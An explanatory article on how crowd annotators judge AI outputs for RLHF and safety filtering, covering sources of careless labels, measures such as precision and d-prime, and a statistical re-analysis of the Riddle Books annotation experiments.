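# How to get crowd annotators to judge AI outputs carefully

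## What do crowd annotators of AI outputs do, and why are some judgements careless?

In crowd annotation, people hired through online platforms label data in small pieces, usually for a fixed payment per piece. Annotators of AI outputs read something a system has written, or look at an action it might take, and record a judgement. Developers use these judgements to train AI systems, to test them and to define what they must not do. The judgements are quick and cheap to collect, but some are careless, which is a problem for developers who treat them as a record of what people want.

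Crowd annotators typically find jobs on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters post short tasks and workers choose among them. *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) recruited workers there to judge hints for Riddle Books, an online game in which children draw diagrams of maths word problems. Only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks could join. Newcomers took a three-question tutorial and then answered six questions. Each screen showed the diagram of a student who had asked for help and a hint that an AI system might give, and the annotator clicked "Yes" or "No" to say whether the hint fitted. In one example the right answer was "No", because the student had already drawn the block of six that stood for the flying cats in the story. The task paid $0.93, or roughly $10 an hour for one of the slower versions, which took about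 five and a half minutes in a pilot.

The Riddle Books annotators were giving a verdict: acceptable or not acceptable. In a verdict task the two possible mistakes can differ a great deal in cost. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, the extended version of the same study, point out that an autonomous system may act on a wrong "yes" and do harm, while a wrong "no" only takes an option away from it. (An annotator who says "no" to everything is perfectly safe and perfectly useless.)

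The other main form is a preference between two outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it for a chat assistant. Annotators asked the assistant for help with any text-based task and saw two replies. They chose the more helpful and honest one, then continued the conversation and chose again at the next turn. In a separate version of the job, annotators tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

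Some projects combine the two forms. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI had annotators rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The annotators then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one careless ranking can add 36 unreliable labels to the data.

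The main difference between the forms, when checking annotators' work, is whether an answer key can exist. Experts wrote each Riddle Books hint for a particular stuck student, so the requesters knew at least one situation per hint where the right answer was "yes". When annotators compare two decent chatbot replies, there is often no answer that is certain to be right.

### From the label to the AI system

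Preferences reach the AI system through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training on human judgements. Annotators rank outputs. The developer pools the labels where several people judged the same thing, fits a reward model to the result, and then tunes the language model so that its outputs score higher. The fitting commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two outputs, A and B, into the probability that people prefer A:

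$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices, whether those choices were hasty or considered. If annotators keep clicking on the worse output, its score rises, and the language model drifts towards whatever those outputs have in common. Some newer methods skip the reward model and tune the language model directly on the preferences, but they use the same labels.

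The damage from careless labels depends on the pattern of the errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deliberately corrupted labels and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing earns about 0.5. The average score was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of the labels made random, and 0.532 with all of them random. So a reward model still learns most of what clean labels would teach it when a quarter of the labels are random, presumably because random errors roughly cancel out.

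That is reassuring about a fairly mild kind of error. Annotators who all favour the longer reply, or the one with more impressive references, don't cancel each other out. (The same experiments included a systematic shift in the labels, which did almost no harm, but shifting labels along a scale is a different thing from rewarding the wrong feature.)

### Four sources of a bad or divergent label

When a label looks wrong, the annotator may not have read the item, may have misunderstood the task, may have read everything but compared the outputs only superficially, or may simply disagree with the person checking the label. More care can fix the first three problems but not disagreement. If an intervention seems to remove disagreement, annotators have probably just learned to conform.

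Not reading is the easiest kind of carelessness to model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator properly attends to some share of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If the share is 80%, a fifth of the labels are coin flips. Half of those are right by luck, so an item with an obvious answer gets the wrong label about one time in ten. The lucky guesses make it hard to tell from any single answer whether the annotator read the item. The coin flip is a simplification, since a real person in a hurry may well click the same button every time.

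An annotator who works hard but misunderstands the task can produce the same data as a careless one. Mandel and colleagues saw many workers struggle to understand the Riddle Books task, even though its correct answers were much more clear-cut than those of an ethical dilemma. The annotator had to keep a story, a diagram and a hint in mind and work out how they were related. Sometimes the requester is at fault. OpenAI's instructions asked annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne objects that a reader could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own view. Annotators can't make up for missing instructions by concentrating harder, so the requester has to take care too.

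The clearest case of shallow comparison comes from Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest replies. The annotators still often preferred replies with broken web links, even though clicking a link is about the easiest way to check a fact. They had read the replies, which looked well researched because of the links, and would have passed any attention check, which tests only whether an annotator is reading. Anthropic had not, however, expected them to do much fact-checking.

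Annotators may also give different labels because they really disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar, and that low agreement between researchers and hired labellers made quality control difficult. On Coyne's account, whether a dissenting label is an error depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the designers, a label that the designers would reject is a mistake. If they serve as witnesses to some fact, a dissenting label may be a mistake or new information. If they represent the public, with some right to decide how the system behaves, their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to collect.

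Estimates of "noise" in preference data don't separate carelessness from other causes of disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.58% in HelpSteer, a public data set of human preferences, and at 38.97% in HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's 2022 project. Ambiguous prompts, which the same paper notes draw more disagreement, probably explain a good part of the gap. It is unlikely that Anthropic's annotators were ten times as careless.

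One group of labels fits none of the four sources neatly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, borrows from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, an answer that someone with no opinion gives anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart answered more or less at random. An annotator can read two replies attentively and still have no opinion about them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent ratings had leaned one way rather than averaging out. Some of the people removed may have held honestly mixed views,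 and the flips alone don't show which majority was better.

### Why a quick answer pays

Much of the carelessness comes from a habit that survey researchers call satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Annotators can do this without any bad intent. For example, an annotator may read the first reply, find it fine, and choose it without properly considering the other.

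Pay per item rewards rushing. At $0.93 a task, someone who takes five and a half minutes earns about $10 an hour, and someone who takes half as long earns about $20, as long as the requester accepts both sets of answers. Liu and colleagues treat this as a textbook case of moral hazard, because the annotator has to make the effort and the company can't see whether they did. They expect annotators to save effort routinely when no one monitors them, and they list tiredness and lack of expertise as more innocent causes of poor answers.

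Workers paid by the hour don't lose money by taking more care, though hourly pay doesn't reward accuracy either. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour. But workers on Mechanical Turk were much faster and produced about 80% of the data, so the project kept using both.

### How laboratories have chosen their annotators

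In 2022 the two companies took nearly opposite approaches to annotator quality. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Those who passed received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a chat room.

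Bai and colleagues chose annotators by their writing rather than by agreement. They invited US workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, looked at the roughly 20 most prolific, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages to the assistant. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well, and prose was easier to spot-check than labels. They banned a few workers for very poor data and otherwise relied on diversity and the wisdom of the crowd. They later found that annotators and Anthropic researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects.

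The agreement rates reported by OpenAI and Anthropic don't quite show that OpenAI's screening worked and Anthropic's trust didn't, because they measure different things. OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's annotators agreed with researchers 63% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without any screening, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening didn't make the labels visibly more uniform. It may still have been worth doing, since annotators can agree without being accurate and much of the screening test was about sensitivity to harmful content.

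Practice in 2025 and 2026 is harder to determine, partly because, as Coyne complains, technical reports often leave such choices half explained or unexplained. Liu and colleagues say the industry relies mainly on expert inspection, in which a senior annotator or manager re-examines a sample of each person's labels. They calculate that this works badly for preference labels because so many of the comparisons are close calls. On three of the four data sets they examined, an inspector would need to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator to tell a committed annotator from a slacker with reasonable confidence. A company that could afford that much inspection could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

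One proposed check is to show annotators some items twice and see whether their answers match. This catches people who answer at random, but it would not catch someone who always picks the longer reply, because that person's answers would match.

Many developers now have little direct contact with the people doing the work. *SURE* (2026), a safety data set, hired crowdworkers through a specialised data company, paid the company's unit rates and did not require it to pass on the workers' characteristics. *SURE* relied on detailed guidelines instead, and used language models to generate part of the data to spare people the harmful content. Developers also increasingly use language models instead of people to do the ranking, which Coyne calls a major new trend, and some annotators presumably let a language model answer for them.

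A requester who still wants careful human judgements can try four fairly cheap methods, all of which Mandel and colleagues tried on Riddle Books. The first is to mix in gold questions, whose correct answers the requester already knows, and discard the work of annotators who get them wrong. The second is to require a written explanation, either for every answer or only for "yes". The third is to show related items in succession, for instance by keeping the student's diagram the same while the hint changes, so that annotators have less to take in each time. The fourth is to add a skip button, as OpenAI did in 2022, so that unsure annotators can move on without guessing.

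## How can one tell whether annotators have become more careful?

Requesters cannot observe care directly. After adding gold questions or a skip button, they see only the answers, the time each one took and perhaps a typed reason, and must infer from these whether annotators thought harder. This is difficult because the most natural measure of success can improve a great deal even when annotators judge no better than before.

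### Measures that need an answer key

If the requester knows the right answers, or has an expert work them out afterwards, the obvious measure is precision, the share of items marked acceptable that really are acceptable. Recall is the share of truly acceptable items that the annotators marked acceptable. The positive rate is the share of all answers that mark an item acceptable, and the requester can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

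Precision matters most when a "yes" lets an AI system act. In the set-up that Mandel and colleagues use, the system may take only those actions that the annotators have allowed in its current situation. If it picks among the allowed actions at random, its chance of doing something unacceptable is one minus the precision. At a precision of 60%, four in ten of its actions would be wrong, however many good actions the annotators had also ruled out. (A system that pursues some reward could do worse than that, if the wrongly allowed actions happen to be the rewarding ones.)

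Annotators can reach high precision by approving a few obvious items and rejecting everything else, so precision needs to be paired with a second measure. Recall would be ideal, but measuring it takes more work because someone has to check the "no" answers too. Mandel and colleagues checked only the "yes" answers and used how many there were as a rough proxy for recall. It is rough because it counts wrong approvals as well as right ones.

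Precision multiplied by the positive rate is a little better as a measure, because it gives the rate of correct "yes" answers. If the requester randomly assigns annotators and items to two versions of a task, the share of acceptable items should be about the same in both. The ratio of the products for the two versions then roughly equals the ratio of their recalls, so the requester can compare the recalls without knowing either one.

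Precision also depends on the share of items that are acceptable. An annotator who approves 75% of acceptable items and about 31% of unacceptable ones has a precision of 71% if half the items are acceptable, 38% if a fifth are, and 11% if one in twenty is. Since precision can vary this much without any change in the annotator, a requester can learn very little about annotators' care by comparing precision between tasks, or between batches with different items.

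The answer key can also be wrong. For Riddle Books, the first author judged whether each "yes" was correct, using an interface that hid which version of the task it came from. This kept the author from favouring one version, but the results still include any mistakes that one person made.

### Measures that need no key

Agreement between annotators is a popular measure of care because it is easy to compute, but it can't reveal mistakes that annotators share. For example, the people who preferred chatbot replies with broken web links would have had high agreement.

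Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that it rises when "yes" becomes rare. Two people who ignore the items and say "yes" 40% of the time at random will agree on 52% of them. If both drop to 10%, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from the two positive rates. Kappa is correctly zero in both cases, but it does not account for mistakes that annotators share.

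Repeating items shows whether annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But they also want 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, so each person has to judge a few hundred items. On Riddle Books, nobody could answer more than 34 questions, not counting the tutorial.

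They call consistency necessary but not sufficient, and rightly, since someone who answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent.

Time spent is useful mainly for detecting answers given too quickly. An annotator can't read a story, a diagram and a hint in two seconds, so a two-second answer is almost certainly careless. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast answers for review. A slow answer is much harder to interpret, because the annotator may have been thinking, away from the screen or working on another requester's task. If the task requires a written explanation, typing alone will make the answers slower.

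### Three ways for precision to rise

Suppose a requester changes the task and precision goes up. The change may have removed careless people, as a filter based on gold questions is designed to do. It may have made the same people think harder about each item. Or it may have raised their threshold, meaning how sure they must be before saying "yes", without making them better at telling good items from bad.

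Any of these is enough for a requester who only wants a safe list of allowed actions, but they have different drawbacks. Removing people means paying for discarded work, or at least recruiting more annotators. A higher threshold loses acceptable items, and a requester can get one more simply, for example by telling annotators to say "yes" only when they are certain. Only harder thinking can be expected to make the same people approve more of the good items and fewer of the bad ones.

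### Better judgement or a stricter threshold?

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for separating people's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their readiness to say "yes". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains it clearly. In annotation, the idea is that each item gives the annotator an impression of how acceptable it is. Acceptable items make a better impression on average, but the impressions made by good and bad items overlap, because some bad items look fine and annotators' attention wanders. The annotator says "yes" whenever the impression exceeds their threshold.

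Raising the threshold for approval reduces both right and wrong approvals. Annotators can make more right approvals and fewer wrong ones only through better discrimination, which means less overlap between how good and bad outputs look to them.

The calculation uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of acceptable items that get a "yes", so it is the same number as recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of unacceptable items that get a "yes". The measure of discrimination, d-prime, is

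$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. An annotator who approves good and bad items equally often has a d-prime of zero.

The same two rates also give a measure of the threshold:

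$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

A positive $c$ means a leaning towards "no", and a negative one a leaning towards "yes".

Precision can rise sharply while d-prime barely changes. In an invented example, annotators judge 200 items, of which 40 are acceptable. Before a change to the task, they answer "yes" to 80 items, and 30 of those answers are correct. After the change, they answer "yes" to 20 items, and 12 of those answers are correct.

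| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 37.5% | 60% |
| Recall (hit rate) | 75% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 31.25% | 5% |
| Positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 82% |
| d-prime | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Threshold ($c$) | −0.09 | 1.08 |

The d-prime was 0.67 − (−0.49) = 1.16 before the change and −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12 after it. So the annotators can tell good items from bad about as well as before, but they have become much more reluctant to say "yes". A requester who looked at precision or overall accuracy would have reported a large success. Accuracy is misleading here because answering "no" to all 200 items would score 80%.

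The change still improves safety if an AI system is going to act on the approvals, because wrong approvals fall from 50 to 8. However, the system can no longer take 18 good actions.

People outside annotation have often confused a shift in someone's threshold with a change in their ability to tell cases apart. Stanislaw and Todorov mention research on juries, in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. They also describe factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' threshold changes, and the remedies that work for that would fail if they were losing their ability to see faults.

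*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) cites findings that training against misinformation may make people more willing to call any statement false, including true ones. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, studied an online game that gives such training and found no evidence that it made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones.

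Thresholds also move for sensible reasons. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), a study of how people overlook things in plain view, notes that observers can adjust their thresholds to the payoffs for right and wrong answers. If an annotator loses money for a wrong "yes" but not for a wrong "no", one should expect their threshold for saying "yes" to rise.

d-prime has its own weaknesses. It is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from good and bad items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption particularly doubtful, and yes-or-no answers can't test it. A requester could test it by asking for a rating instead, say from 1 ("certainly unacceptable") to 4 ("certainly acceptable"). Each cut-off on the scale gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so four possible ratings trace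 the trade-off at three different thresholds. In the invented example a drop from 1.16 to 1.12 is far too small to mean anything, and a somewhat larger change might still come from unequal spreads.

In a small sample, annotators may wrongly approve nothing, which makes the false-alarm rate zero and its $z$ minus infinity. Researchers avoid this by slightly adjusting the counts. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), a neuroscience study, uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items each is divided by. With very few items, though, the correction noticeably affects the result.

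If the requester has scored only the "yes" answers, d-prime is still within reach, given a reasonable guess at the share of items that are acceptable:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{positive rate}}{\text{share acceptable}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{(1 - \text{precision}) \times \text{positive rate}}{1 - \text{share acceptable}}$$

The "before" figures give a hit rate of 0.375 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 75%, as it should be. Since the share is a guess, it makes sense to try several values and see whether the conclusion holds.

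### Better thinking or fewer careless people?

d-prime can't separate harder thinking from the removal of careless people, because both raise it. Suppose that half the annotators are attentive, approving 75% of acceptable items and 10% of unacceptable ones, while the other half flip a coin. If a fifth of the items are acceptable, the whole group has a precision of about 34% and a d-prime of 0.84. Take out the coin-flippers and precision rises to 65% and d-prime to 1.96, although nobody has changed how they judge anything.

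To find out whether people think harder, the requester has to score everyone's answers before filtering any out, or compare the same people with and without the intervention. Counting the people who quit also helps, because a compulsory text box may drive away impatient workers and so act as an unintended filter.

Removing people can also shift the threshold of the group that remains, as the evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues illustrates. They looked for inconsistency in two data sets. One was PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from the recruitment platform Prolific each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

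Ghafouri and colleagues counted an inconsistency whenever one annotator gave nearly identical items scores at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (about 20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (about 36%). One PRISM annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Both percentages should be read with caution. Counting a wider pool of comparisons raises the PRISM figure from 20% to 55%. In PluriHarms nobody saw the same request twice, so the comparison used seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers considered one request worse than the other in four of those pairs, so a careful annotator might well have scored them differently. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. That is probably the fairest figure for PluriHarms, though scores for one of these three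 pairs, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, differed by 15 points on average, perhaps because the annotators saw a difference that the researchers didn't.

To decide which PluriHarms annotators were inconsistent overall, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same person's ratings}}$$

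A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. But requests on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues built their collection to run from benign to plainly harmful, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme gets a higher ratio than one who rates everything about children at 90. The measure may therefore penalise some of the distinctions that a requester wants.

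The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated small panels. For each of the 150 requests, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure for flipped verdicts comes from this simulation, but only the two counts together come close to it. Filtering therefore probably changed about 11% of verdicts (17 of 150).

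Some of those flips would have happened anyway. Li and colleagues chose nearly two thirds of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a panel of five can easily reach either verdict. A random half of the annotators would also have produced a few different verdicts.

The consistent half of the panel rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering by consistency made the panel stricter. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether the stricter verdicts were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the inconsistency, since people who failed attention checks had already been dropped from PluriHarms. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

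### Small counts and repeated workers

Annotators who become cautious give few "yes" answers, so precision is often calculated from only a handful of them. Mandel and colleagues therefore used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value exactly, whereas the more familiar chi-squared test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when counts are small.

When there are only a few "yes" answers, even a large rise in precision can miss the conventional 5% significance level. Suppose one version of a task produces six "yes" answers, of which one is correct, and another version also produces six, of which five are correct. Precision is 17% in the first and 83% in the second. If the version made no difference, all 924 ways of placing the six correct answers among the twelve would be equally likely. Of these, 36 put exactly five in the second version and one puts all six there, so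 chance alone would favour the second version at least this strongly in 37 cases out of 924, or 4%. A two-sided test also counts the 37 cases that favour the first version equally strongly, which makes 8%.

Even this calculation is too generous if several answers come from one person, because it treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. A worker who has misunderstood the task will probably get most of their answers wrong for the same reason. In the baseline version of Riddle Books, 37 "yes" answers came from just five workers. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of independent answers is

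$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the average number per worker and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same worker. If that correlation were 0.3, which is only an assumption, the 37 answers would be worth about 13 independent ones. Mandel and colleagues limited each worker to five rounds of the task so that a few people wouldn't dominate the data. The limit helps, but it doesn't make one person's answers independent.

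Larger studies can account statistically for the dependence among one person's ratings. Li and colleagues had 15,000 ratings from only 100 people. To test which features of a request made it seem harmful, they used a statistical model that gave each annotator their own baseline. With this model, a person who rates everything 20 points too high doesn't count as 150 separate pieces of evidence that the requests are harmful. The baseline corrects for an annotator's general severity, but not for a misunderstanding that affects only some kinds of item.

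With few workers, a simpler method is to calculate each worker's precision and then shuffle the workers between the versions, as Fisher's test shuffles answers. If each version has three workers, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 10%, however many questions each worker answers.

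## What happened when the interventions were tested on the same task?

Mandel and colleagues tested all four methods on Riddle Books, so a reader can compare them without allowing for differences in item difficulty between studies. But the numbers are small, and one of the main conclusions depends on half an answer.

### The task and the workers

Riddle Books is for children in third to fifth grade. If a story gives John six apples and four grapes, the student draws a block for the apples, a block for the grapes and a bracket around both for the total. BrainPOP's *Riddle Books Step Guide* (2017) lists seven categories of problem, from basic addition to fractions with several operations.

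The game's original hints didn't seem to help much, so the Center for Game Science, which developed the game, asked education experts for new ones. The Center planned to give the roughly 100 new hints to an AI system that would learn from experience which ones worked best. The Center first tried showing each hint only in the exact situation an expert had written it for, but the results were poor, probably because this left the system almost no choice. Letting the system show any hint in any situation would also have been risky, because a hint that is right for one diagram can be false or misleading for another.

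The annotators had to work out where else each hint would fit. A situation was a level of the game plus the student's diagram. There were about 540 situations, and pairing each one with every hint gave around 54,000 combinations. Each $0.93 task produced at most six answers that the requesters didn't already know, so getting one opinion on each combination would have cost more than $8,000 before Amazon's fees. The software picked each hint and situation independently at random, so most of the pairs presumably didn't match.

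The software randomly assigned each worker to a version when they accepted their first task, and kept them in it for any later tasks. Workers didn't choose their version, so differences in results between versions should come from the versions themselves or from chance.

Every version included one positive gold question per task, which showed a hint with the situation an expert had written it for. Mandel and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who said "no" to one of these. This check can't catch people who say "yes" to everything, a serious gap when wrong approvals are the main worry. The first author then scored only the remaining "yes" answers, blind.

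### Experiment 1: more training or stricter checks

Experiment 1 had 68 participants, who completed 111 tasks. Mandel and colleagues compared a baseline version, which had the three-question tutorial and the positive gold question, with three alternatives. In "tutorial overload", all but one of the questions in a worker's first task were extra tutorial questions, with an explanation after each answer. In "gold overload", all but one were gold questions, both positive and negative. The fake gold version included a made-up hint that suited no diagram, such as a message about how few questions were left.

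| Version | "Yes" answers kept | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| Tutorial overload | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| Gold overload | 6 | 3 | not stated |
| Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% |

Mandel and colleagues expected the extra tutorials to raise precision, but they didn't. The researchers offer three possible reasons, none of which they tested. In the 2019 preprint, they suggest that workers who see many questions with ready-made answers may decide the task is mostly for training and stop trying, or that some workers may be impossible to train for a task this complex because they lack the time or motivation, or are distracted. In the 2020 version, they suggest instead that the simple choice between "Yes" and "No" led workers to underestimate how much thought the task needed.

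It isn't clear that the training failed, however. Seven correct answers out of 28 are compatible with a true precision between about 11% and 45%, even if the answers were independent, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. The design also made the two versions hard to compare. A worker's first task in the tutorial version contained only one real question, so nobody could contribute a second "yes" without coming back for another task. At least 22 of the 28 answers must have come from people who returned, whereas a baseline worker could contribute several in one sitting. People who return may be more motivated than average, or they may just have found a quick way to finish the tasks.

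Training does help on some complex tasks. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of training crowd workers for difficult web searches and found that expert examples beat the others on nearly every measure. An expert's search can teach workers a reusable strategy. The Riddle Books workers may not have learned anything they could reuse from five more explanations about particular diagrams.

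### Is the fake gold result significant?

Fake gold had by far the highest precision of the versions with a stated figure, and Mandel and colleagues report that it was significantly better than both the baseline (p = 0.047) and tutorial overload (p = 0.042). But 61% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of nine, since five would be 56% and six would be 67%.

Rerunning the tests shows which number went into them. In Fisher's exact test, six correct answers out of nine for fake gold give a p of 0.047 against the baseline's ten out of 37, and 0.042 against tutorial overload's seven out of 28. Both match the published figures. The published p of 0.62 for fake gold against gold overload fits six out of nine against three out of six, so precision with gold overload was probably 50%.

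The preprint also says that only one-sided explanations ever raised precision above 65%. I would otherwise guess that the figure is a misprint for 67%.

More likely, the first author gave one borderline hint half a mark, and someone then rounded the total up because Fisher's test needs whole numbers. A later experiment's precision of 45% on 37 answers fits this explanation, since 16.5 correct answers would give 45% but neither 16 nor 17 would.

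The rounding matters because, with five correct answers out of nine, the p-value for fake gold against the baseline rises to about 0.13. Mandel and colleagues also report three comparisons in this experiment. The usual correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and neither of the two significant results meets it.

The evidence is weaker still because some workers answered more than once. With the assumed correlation of 0.3, the 37 baseline answers are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the nine fake gold answers to about eight. A test on samples of that size gives a p between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on rounding. Fake gold may well have helped, but Experiment 1 is weak evidence that it did. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 version that many of their samples were small.

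### Experiment 2: explanations, continuity and a skip button

Because fake gold looked the most promising, Mandel and colleagues included it in every version in Experiment 2. One group had fake gold alone, and each of the others had one addition. In total, 127 participants completed 263 tasks.

In the one-sided explanation version, workers had to type an explanation of at least eight words at a fifth-grade reading level after clicking "Yes", but not after clicking "No". The continuity version kept the student's diagram fixed throughout a task and highlighted each change of hint. The skip version put a large "Skip" button between "Yes" and "No", with a note that workers could use it without penalty. Anyone who skipped got another question of the same type, so nobody could avoid the gold questions by skipping them.

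| Version | "Yes" answers kept | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake gold alone | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| With one-sided explanation | 15 | 9 | 87% |
| With continuity | 26 | 15 | not stated |
| With skip button | 33 | 13 | not stated |

The result for one-sided explanations is much more robust than any result in Experiment 1. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 15 with explanations, against 7 out of 23 with fake gold alone (Fisher's test, p of about 0.001). The first author would have had to mark at least four wrong answers as correct in the explanation version before the difference lost significance. Repeated workers are also less of a problem, because workers averaged fewer than two answers each in both versions.

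Mandel and colleagues ran Experiment 2 in two stages and combined the results, according to a footnote in the preprint. If researchers collect more data because the first batch fell short of significance, they are more likely to get a false positive. With two equal batches and a test after each, the risk rises from 5% to about 8%. Mandel and colleagues don't explain why they ran a second stage, but a p-value of 0.001 is too small for this to matter much.

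The counts also suggest that the workers did more than raise their threshold for approval. With one-sided explanations, wrong approvals fell from 16 to two, while correct approvals rose from seven to 13. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced both. This assumes that the two versions produced similar total numbers of answers. Random assignment makes that plausible, but workers could stop whenever they liked. Mandel and colleagues don't give the totals for Experiment 2, so one can't calculate recall or d-prime. In Experiment 3, which compared one-sided with two-sided explanations, precision with the one-sided version was again high, at 73%.

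The evidence for continuity and the skip button is much weaker. Mandel and colleagues write that both appeared to improve precision, and they include a bar chart, but they give neither the percentages nor a significance test. To differ significantly from fake gold alone, continuity would have needed at least 16 correct answers out of 26, and the skip button at least 20 out of 33, which is about 61% in each case. One-sided explanations were the only method to exceed 65%, so a significant result for either of the other two would have had to fall between about 61% and 65%, and Mandel and colleagues would presumably have mentioned it. Either method could still have produced a useful improvement that the experiment was too small to establish.

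### Fake gold in three experiments

The fake gold version also served as a comparison in Experiment 4, which mainly tested an interface for writing general rules instead of judging hints one at a time. In that comparison, 26 workers gave 269 "yes" answers that passed the filter. The first author scored a random 98 of them, and precision was 24%. Precision for nearly the same version of the task was therefore 61%, then 30%, then 24%.

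The first drop could be due to chance. Six correct answers out of nine are compatible with a true precision anywhere from 30% to 93%, and the difference between Experiments 1 and 2 has a p-value of about 0.11. Across all three experiments, about 37 out of 130 scored answers were correct, or 28%, almost the same as the baseline's 27%. The comparison is rough, because different workers took part each time and the baseline ran only in Experiment 1. Even so, it gives little reason to believe that fake gold alone doubles precision.

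Experiment 4 also produced more surviving approvals per task, about 2.3 compared with roughly 0.35 for the fake gold version in Experiment 2, assuming the four versions there had equal shares of the tasks. Either workers had become much more willing to say "yes", or many more of them were passing the gold questions.

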